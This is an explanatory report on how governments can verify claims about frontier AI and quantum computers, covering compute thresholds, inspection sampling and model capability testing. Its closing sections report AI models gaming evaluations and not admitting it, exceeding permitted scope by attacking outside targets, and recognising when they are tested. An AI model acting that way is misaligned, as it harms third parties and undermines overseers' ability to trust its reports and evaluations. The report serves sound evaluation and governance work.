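# How governments can verify claims about advanced AI and quantum computers

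## What has to be verified, and by whom

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a claim is true, to an agreed level of confidence. Governments have the most practice at it with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating ways to check each other's missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces that history from 1945 onwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing now raise a similar problem. Companies and states make large claims about both, and the officials who have to act on those claims often cannot see the evidence themselves.

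A government might need to verify a company's claim that its quantum computer will be useful by 2033. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set that date for its review of companies' designs, which aims to find out whether anyone can by then build a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost. IBM, one of the companies under review, expects to deliver its first "fault-tolerant" system, which corrects its own errors as it computes, in 2029.

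In a hypothetical case, a state promises its rivals not to train any AI model above an agreed size, and later declares that it has kept the promise. Researchers have begun to work out how to check such a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three goals for such agreements: locating the computers, showing that known computers are not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic.

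The quantum firm is making a *capability claim*, which is about what a system can or cannot do. The state is making a *compliance claim*, which is that a company or state is keeping to a rule or agreement. Evidence for a capability claim lies mostly in the system itself, and a firm that wants a contract has good reason to let evaluators examine it. PsiQuantum, another company in DARPA's programme, describes on-site reviews, live demonstrations and tests of individual components. Evidence for a compliance claim lies in a party's conduct, which may span a whole territory, and a party that is cheating will try to hide it.

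The two kinds of claim sometimes overlap. A rule might forbid releasing any AI model that scores above some level on a test of dangerous skills. Whether the company has complied then depends on a capability claim, and in this case the company gains from a low score.

### Neighbouring terms

Diplomats, scientists and engineers use the word "verification" differently. A panel of government experts quoted by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses it to mean collecting, collating and analysing information to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". That covers only claims about compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the word much more broadly, to include the results of capability tests, the size of a developer's computing resources and the properties of a training run. Engineers use it more narrowly. In the Singapore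 AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means assessing whether a system works as specified.

Monitoring means collecting data. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* gives the arms control examples of IAEA cameras in nuclear facilities and the analysis of air, water or soil for traces of forbidden activity. A camera feed becomes part of verification when somebody compares it with what the state declared and reaches a judgement.

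In AI, evaluation means testing a model to measure what it does. The score may be excellent evidence, but a verifier still has to check whether the tested model is the one the company runs and whether anyone altered the result.

Enforcement follows a finding and can take the form of a fine, a sanction or the loss of access to equipment. There are good reasons to keep it separate from verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution with any checking device that could also shut a computer down, and suggest that several parties should have to approve a shutdown. Good verification also doesn't guarantee that a dispute ends well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, had on-site inspections and a standing commission for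 compliance questions. It still collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not settle the matter. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise such concerns early and in confidence, before public accusations become policy.

Verification also doesn't show whether a rule was worth having. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but the model might still be dangerous.

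### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A firm with a working quantum computer can prove that the machine works by running it on a problem whose answer others can check. The state in the other case can't offer an equivalent demonstration, because it has to persuade its rivals that something did not happen anywhere.

Baker and colleagues split that task in two. For declared uses of large-scale computing, inspectors can check that a model came from the training process the developer described, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors must account for all the work done in the data centres they know about, and then show that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, which requires a search with no clear end point.

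Suppose a state declares 100 data centres, one of which is running a forbidden job. If inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of catching the violation, even if every inspection is infallible. Visiting all 100 would make detection certain, but inspectors would still miss a violation at a site the state had not declared.

A clean result therefore lowers suspicion without removing it, and the suspicion that remains depends on how much there was at the start. Suppose an official starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, and that inspections would detect cheating 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The chance of a clean result is 0.8 (no cheating) plus 0.2 × 0.2 (undetected cheating), or 0.84. The chance of cheating given a clean result is 0.04 divided by 0.84, or about 5 per cent. A colleague who started at 50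 per cent would still put the chance at about 17 per cent after the same result. Rival states are likely to start with very different estimates, which is one reason to agree beforehand on how much confidence is enough.

Treaty writers can take some of the burden off inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation officials may already presume the worst of a state that refuses. Inspectors would then not have to find prohibited activity at every site they are barred from entering, though this helps only with sites they know about.

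Capability claims can also be negative, such as "This model cannot help a novice build a weapon" or "We have no quantum computer able to break codes." A failed attempt by testers to get such help from the model is weak support for the first claim, since better testers might have succeeded. The second International AI Safety Report found that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in real-world use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

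A capability is easy to demonstrate only once the system exists. The claim about 2033 is a forecast, so reviewers have to judge designs, components and plans, and give their answer as a probability. DARPA estimates that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed.

### Three institutions and their questions

Armed forces need to know whether a system works and what their rivals have. Janes, the defence publisher, touched on both questions when it reported that DARPA hopes to predict whether quantum computing will become a critical industrial tool, one that could serve US forces or their opponents. The first question is much easier to answer, because a ministry that is buying a system can write tests into the contract and withhold payment until the supplier passes them. To find out what a rival has, the ministry depends on intelligence.

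Regulators check whether companies are obeying the law. Within their own territory they can compel answers, but only to the questions the law lets them ask, and a company usually knows far more about its product than they do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes rules in the European Union, the United States and China that combine audits with developers' own reports, and it warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Outside checks are useful even when nobody suspects bad faith, because a developer may be honestly mistaken about its own model.

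Diplomats need to know whether the other state is keeping its word. They cannot compel inspections, so the other state must consent to each one and will weigh it against the secrets it might expose. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how far this can shape an agreement. Washington and Moscow had discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but, as Mayhew and colleagues relate, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which each could monitor with its own sensors and satellites. Underground tests stayed legal. The parties banned only what they could verify, and there is no obvious reason why an AI agreement would escape the same pressure.

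The same evidence may bear on all three questions, but the institutions cannot easily share it. An intelligence agency may be sure of what it knows about a rival's data centre but unable to show it to anyone without exposing a source. One drawback of using national intelligence for verification, according to Baker and colleagues, is that third parties have difficulty confirming it. A regulator may have a duty to keep a company's test results secret. So a government's negotiators may be unable to present evidence that another part of the government already holds.

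### What an AI model is made of

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers set the weights through *training*. They feed the model huge quantities of text or other data, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The weights fit on ordinary storage, so anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

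Nobody can yet determine what a model can do by examining its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, still too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party. Verifiers therefore test a model to check claims about what it can do, and rely largely on the hardware to check claims about how a developer made it.

Training and inference both use *compute*, the processing work that chips perform, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. For example, if 10,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, run at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who knows the number and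 type of chips at a site can therefore calculate an upper limit on the training it could have done in a given period.

An agreed limit on model size looks checkable because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, needs very large amounts of compute. Baker and colleagues consider AI activity worth overseeing when it uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Such chips sit in large data centres that are hard to conceal, and few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and leave little trace.

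A count of a site's chips shows what the site could have done, but not whether it used them for training or inference, because the same chips can do both.

### Qubits, and the trouble with counting them

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Qubits can also be entangled, so that measuring one gives information about another. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so the memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate them grows exponentially. Simulating 30 qubits takes about 16 gigabytes and simulating 50 takes over 16 petabytes, a million times as much, according to *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

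Measuring a quantum computer collapses its combination of states to a single result, so it can't simply try every answer and return the best one. Quantum algorithms have to make the right result likely, and operators often repeat a run many times to find it. Such algorithms exist for only some problems. One is factoring large numbers, and much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of doing this.

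The main obstacle is error. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb a qubit, and a long calculation fails if the errors pile up. *Error correction* combines many hardware units, called *physical qubits*, into one reliable unit, called a *logical qubit*. It spreads one unit of information across the physical qubits so that the machine can detect and repair faults as it runs. Most methods need hundreds to thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. In December 2024, Google reported an important step. Its logical qubit became more reliable as its engineers added physical qubits, which the theory requires.

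Anyone checking a claim needs to know the ratio of physical to logical qubits, because the physical count in a press release doesn't by itself show how powerful the machine is. At 1,000 to one, a machine with 10,000 physical qubits yields ten logical qubits. IBM says a newer error-correcting code is roughly 10 to 14 times as efficient as the standard method. If the hardware could run that code, the same machine would yield 100 or more logical qubits.

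Physical qubits also differ from one firm to the next. Some companies use superconducting circuits near absolute zero, while others use trapped ions, neutral atoms, particles of light or electrons in silicon. When Krelina wrote in July 2025, superconducting machines had reached hundreds of reliable qubits and silicon ones about ten, though the silicon devices had improved faster. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) describes this diversity as a significant difficulty for the agency's reviewers, because quantum computing, unlike classical computing, has no single dominant architecture.

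A limit on AI training can be expressed roughly as a number of chips running for a number of months, and the chips are standard products housed in large buildings. By contrast, a limit on the number of qubits would treat very unequal machines as equal, and a better error-correcting code could suddenly make it obsolete. Quantum computers are also few and still experimental. Krelina found no practical task on which they beat ordinary computers, and in October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, in a report described in The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*, noted that they cannot break the encryption federal agencies rely on. For now, most quantum verification therefore consists of testing claims about what individual machines can do. Having few machines means fewer places to watch, but without a standard part to count, an outside observer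 is less likely to notice that one machine has been left out.

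## Writing a claim that can be checked

DARPA's question to the quantum firms is close to a checkable claim. It specifies an object (a quantum computer), a threshold (computational value greater than cost) and a date (2033), although reviewers could argue at length about how to measure value. Two governments might well announce the aim of "no dangerous AI training", which specifies no object, threshold or date. Two honest inspectors could see every chip and record in a data centre and still disagree about whether its owner had broken the rule.

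*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn such goals into claims that somebody can check. The paper has American, Chinese and European authors. The Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published it in November 2026.

### From an aim to a claim

A claim that can be checked cannot use the word "dangerous", because no instrument measures danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It describes the science as too immature for that and uses the amount of compute in the main training run as a stand-in.

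Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes as his example an agreement between the United States and China. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and nobody may carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. A state's yearly declaration under an agreement like this might read:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2028, nobody in our territory or under our control used more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one AI model, except in runs that we declared at least 30 days beforehand. Each model's total includes all its later training. To support this claim, we offer a list of all our AI chips, tamper-evident records of their use, and access to any listed site within 72 hours.

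The object is "any one AI model", and the sentence about later training stops a developer from splitting one large run into two permitted ones. The words "under our control" cover a company that rents chips abroad. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements use similar language, covering peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Inspectors can use the dates to work out which records to ask for. Without the last sentence, a state could accept the rule and then object to every method of checking it.

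Some of the wording is still vague. The parties would need a list of the chips that count as AI chips, like the one US export controls already have, and a test for when a heavily retrained model counts as a new one.

The declaration covers both declared and undeclared runs, which Baker and colleagues treat as separate tasks. The IAEA learned why the difference matters in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material was found in states that had comprehensive agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model protocol in 1997.

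Inspectors can check completeness by arithmetic for the chips they know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that verifiers locate the chips, set aside sites too small to matter, and show that the rest had too little unexplained chip time for a forbidden run. The site in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 6.9 million of them. If inspectors confirm that 16 million went on declared work, 5.6 million remain. That is too few for the run at 40 per cent of full speed but enough at 60 per cent, when it needs only 4.6 million. A prudent verifier therefore assumes the highest efficiency that a cheat could achieve. Setting aside small sites is also risky, because several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips might share one training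 run.

### Three ways to supply the evidence

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. If these names have their ordinary meanings, proposals by other researchers show what each approach might involve.

Oversight relies on people with a right to inspect or speak out, such as inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants legal protection for employees so that they can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say. Employees' reports are probably the best chance of learning about an undeclared run, since a large one needs a sizeable staff. The weakness of oversight is that the other side has to trust the inspector, and that an inspector in the building sees more than is needed to check the claim.

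Proof relies on mathematics or on repeating a calculation. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the result. Without seeing the data, the other party can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. Such a proof can be extremely strong, but it covers only the computation submitted to it.

Infrastructure-based methods use chips and buildings designed to produce evidence. For example, the time a chip takes to answer servers around the world might show roughly where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

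The draft declaration needs all three. Built-in location checks and inspectors' counts would support the chip list, proofs would support the usage records, and whistleblowers would guard against a false list. Both sides also have to accept the evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article carried by Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Dong complains that Americans judge American models largely by American standards, with little transparency about who assessed them. A test result produced that way would do little to convince the Chinese government.

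It is not entirely clear how much of this is possible now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need heavy investment first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that most of the methods it reviews need years of research. The two findings are compatible because physical access can often replace missing technology, so a state that wants verification soon will probably have to admit more inspectors.

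### Compute, capability or money

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The 10,000-chip site would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290.

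The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a large run can leave evidence before the model is finished, as Daley notes. But the same amount of compute doesn't always produce the same capability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that originally took 10²⁶, and stay well under the American threshold.

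After the main run, developers go on training a model on worked examples or by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A rule that counts only the main run leaves this training out. California's law adds later training by the developer to the total, but the verifier then has to follow the model for as long as the developer keeps training it. Copies held by others are even harder to follow.

Daley observes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can also gain new abilities by using more compute during inference, without another training run. A limit on training doesn't cover these gains. Daley also warns that developers may spread a training run across several firms or countries, leaving inspectors to work out which pieces belong together.

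A threshold based on measured capability avoids some of these difficulties. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend thresholds for the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed one would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. Such thresholds target the danger much more directly, and a good test will detect gains from efficiency, later training and inference. However, testers need a model to test, so they can give little warning before training starts. They may also miss some of what the model can do, and they can't test a model that its owner keeps secret.

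Spending is the third candidate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Auditors know how to check accounts, and a cost threshold spares small firms. But a fixed sum buys more compute each year as chips improve. A company that owns its chips also has some freedom in allocating their cost, and a state laboratory may not pay market prices. Someone who steals a finished model spends almost nothing and uses almost no training compute.

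Between rival states, compute looks like the best trigger for closer checks, because it is the only one of the three that outsiders can estimate from physical evidence during training. But it is a poor final measure of danger. Daley calls it a warning indicator that will have to change with the technology, so an agreement should include a date for revising the compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. That might slow the improvements that make a compute limit less effective over time, but research needs far less equipment than a large training run and would be much harder to monitor.

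The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argues that the arms-control method of counting and capping doesn't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states are competing over inputs such as compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious argument about whether states would want a cap. It is less persuasive about whether a cap could be checked, since compute is one of those inputs and chips can be counted.

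### How much confidence is enough

The IAEA says it cannot provide absolute assurance. It aims for credible assurance, and for a risk of early detection high enough to deter a state from cheating. To plan inspections, it has to express these aims as quantities.

The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Timely detection* depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The goal is to detect a diversion within one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

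The parties to an AI agreement could set its goals in the same way. If the owner of a site with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example secretly diverted 5 per cent of them, those 5,000 chips would complete 10²⁵ operations in 58 days and 10²⁶ in about 19 months. Inspectors who visited once a year might catch the larger run in progress, but could easily arrive months after the smaller one had ended. If the owner diverted only 1 per cent, the larger run would take about eight years. The parties must therefore choose the threshold before they can decide how small a diversion inspectors must find and how often inspectors must visit. They must also allow for an owner who diverts a small share of the chips at each of many sites.

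Late detection does more harm with AI than with plutonium. Inspectors who find plutonium missing may still have time to stop a bomb, but a trained model can be copied in hours. A system that detects the training run only after the model has been copied provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning".

Engineers can calculate what a given number of inspections would find, but governments decide how much risk to accept. The test-ban talks that ended in 1963 show how badly that decision can go. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections in August 1960, after the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition after the Cuban missile crisis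 but would accept no more than two or three inspections a year. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven.

The United States insisted on inspections partly because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Washington maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal tests below five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written that March, argued that advances in seismology made this insistence look unwarranted. Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number of inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley concludes that three and seven were both political judgements about acceptable doubt. Opponents of a ban could always describe the best conditions for hiding an explosion in a large cavern, while supporters could stress how hard that would be.

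The two sides were four inspections apart, and they also disagreed over procedures and treaty language. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July 1963. The treaty left out underground tests.

### How many checks to make

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the racks in a data centre (the cabinets that hold the chips) are in undeclared use. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one violation, is therefore:

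1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, where *p* is the share of racks in undeclared use and *n* is the number of checks. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5 per cent, this comes to 58.4, so inspectors need 59 checks. If *p* is 1 per cent, they need 299. The number of checks needed is approximately 3 ÷ *p*. The total number of racks hardly matters if it is large, so 59 checks work about as well among 100,000 racks as among 10,000.

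The formula also illustrates the dispute of 1963. If 10 per cent of the ambiguous tremors in a year had been secret tests, three random inspections would have had a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have had a 52 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven inspections would have left plenty of doubt. Three might still have been enough to deter a cautious government.

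The formula needs correcting when the list of sites is short, because inspectors don't visit the same site twice. If one of 100 sites is guilty, the formula gives an 18 per cent chance of detecting it in 20 visits, but the true chance is 20 per cent. The formula also calls for 299 visits to reach a 95 per cent chance, when 95 are enough.

The most important assumption is that the list includes every rack, because checking the listed racks cannot reveal others at an undeclared site. The list itself therefore needs checking. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes confidential hardware inventories modelled on the itemised lists of material that nuclear facilities submit. The IAEA compares those lists with its own inspection data and with outside information such as news reports and trade records. Krawec rates the feasibility of AI inventories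 as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If checks succeed only half the time, 59 of them give a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95, and inspectors need 119 to get back to 95. If the owner can disguise forbidden work perfectly, the chance of detection is zero. Inspectors must also choose the racks at random, and the owner must not learn the choice early enough to move the work. The checks are not independent if inspectors take all their racks from one hall and the violation is in another.

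### Who pays for a false alarm

By the same formula, more checks also make a false alarm against an honest state more likely. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of flagging innocent work as a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 per cent over 59 checks and 95 per cent over the 299 checks needed to find a small violation. An inspectorate that ran 299 checks and treated every alarm as proof would almost certainly accuse an honest state. The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests of nuclear accounts to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less.

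In 1963 a false alarm would usually have been caused by an earthquake, and most of the burden would have fallen on Moscow, which would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a place where no violation had occurred. A false alarm about AI might force a company to interrupt work on expensive chips or show inspectors a commercial secret. False alarms also harm the inspectorate, because after enough of them people may ignore a real one. A missed violation, by contrast, mainly harms the rival state. The side under inspection will therefore want a higher bar for raising an alarm than its rival will.

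A second, independent check on each alarm eases the conflict. If each check wrongly flags innocent work 1 per cent of the time, both will do so only once in 10,000 times. If each detects a real violation 90 per cent of the time, both will do so 81 per cent of the time. Inspectors looking for a 1 per cent violation must therefore raise the number of initial checks from 332 to 369. Across all 369, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is below 4 per cent.

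The parties have to agree on the procedure before anyone suspects a violation. In Daley's example, a joint secretariat compares usage records with chip inventories and asks for supervised access only when the comparison suggests a violation. The parties have already agreed what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. The draft declaration above would need similar terms specifying how many unexplained racks justify a query, how long the state has to answer it in private, and who compensates the operator if the explanation is innocent.

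## Testing what an AI model can do

Nobody has a list of everything an AI model can do, so inspectors can't sample its abilities at random as they can the racks in a data centre. They have to pick the abilities that matter, set tasks that need them and see whether the model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and publishes many of its results.

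### Choosing a threat and building tasks

Testers start with a threat specific enough to suggest a task, such as "this model could take over a company's network without human help". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely released model, defines "Critical" cyber capability this way. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human involved.

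AISI uses two kinds of cyber task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which makes scoring simple. The institute has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack combines many skills, so AISI also builds simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves technology that runs industrial equipment.

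### What testers can see and switch off

The most limited form of access is the public interface, where testers type requests and see what an ordinary user would get. But if the model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it is able to do the task.

Testers can measure a model's underlying capability if the developer removes its safeguards. The developer may switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous content, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual refusals. According to OpenAI, AISI had the classifiers for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disabled for this purpose. Refusals can change a score a lot. On a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 per cent, or 63 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for the questions it refused. Testers need the safeguards back on to find out whether a determined user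 can get round them.

Some testers can also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This may show whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge or misread the task. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour, had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It could not read the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

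Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, study its inner workings and retrain it to see whether a missing skill is easy to add. Retraining is an important test for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, so others can retrain them too. AISI examined open-weight biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training by somebody else might undo its effect, a risk that testing only the published model would have missed.

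Developers of closed models have good commercial and security reasons not to hand over the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution that uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies a private model, the evaluator supplies private test questions, and both review the code that runs the test. Each learns only the final results. The board warns that the protection probably won't hold against every method a state could use.

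Internal records can reveal things that testing can't. For example, only the training data can show for certain whether a model was trained on the test answers. Records of real use also make better tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to compare how often each model did something a user would strongly object to. An outsider would have needed the company's files to build that test.

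### Drawing out the best performance

*Elicitation* is the work testers do to get the best performance a model is capable of. They choose the model's instructions, the software tools it can use, and a limit on the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

The token budget makes a large difference. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it always solved all six. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit.

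A score also needs a human comparison, because a 70 per cent success rate could mean that the model is expert or that the tasks are easy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by the experience they typically require, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models, have very few human timings.

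OpenAI gave its laboratory test to 12 biologists with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 36 per cent, as the baseline. Astra scored higher, even with its refusals counted against it. But with only 12 people taking the test, the baseline depends heavily on the scores of two or three of them.

### The UK cyber results of 2026

In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, had become the first to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It didn't finish "Cooling Tower".

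In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, although Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10.

Ten attempts per version are too few to conclude that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good. At the 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, because it came on a separate range that no model had finished before.

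The two ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluation firm Irregular, describes September tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in which the firm had planted no weaknesses. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On a separate set of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent. The company judged that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level.

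AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions. It placed the model in simulated cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A capability test doesn't measure this tendency, because it only shows what a model can do when told to try.

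In an earlier exercise, AISI gave agents (models that act on their own over many steps) live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. Across 122 runs with seven models, some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI says they didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI has since tightened its security. A closed simulation like the one AISI used later is much safer, but a model can more easily recognise it as a test.

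### Scores that are too high

A model may reach the flag without using the skill that the task was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to act outside the rules of the task. The models did so in between 7.8 per cent of runs, for Mythos Preview, and 14.1 per cent, for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They didn't reliably admit it when asked, so testers have to monitor the runs and read the records of what the model did. US AISI (2024), the American counterpart at the time, already did this when it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the British institute.

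Memorized training data can also inflate a score. Astra got full marks on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects some of those flaws appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memorization doesn't explain its whole advantage.

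Test designers can also give away part of the answer. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because a label in the test environment let some versions of the model work out how many options were correct.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks to that effect. In Apollo's tests, Astra made such remarks in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 51 per cent.

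OpenAI found a much lower rate, 9.6 per cent, when it replayed its employees' coding tasks, although the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 2.8 per cent. Replayed work probably looks more genuine to the model than a scenario written to tempt it into misbehaving. Disguising a test is difficult, though. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal who was running the test, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

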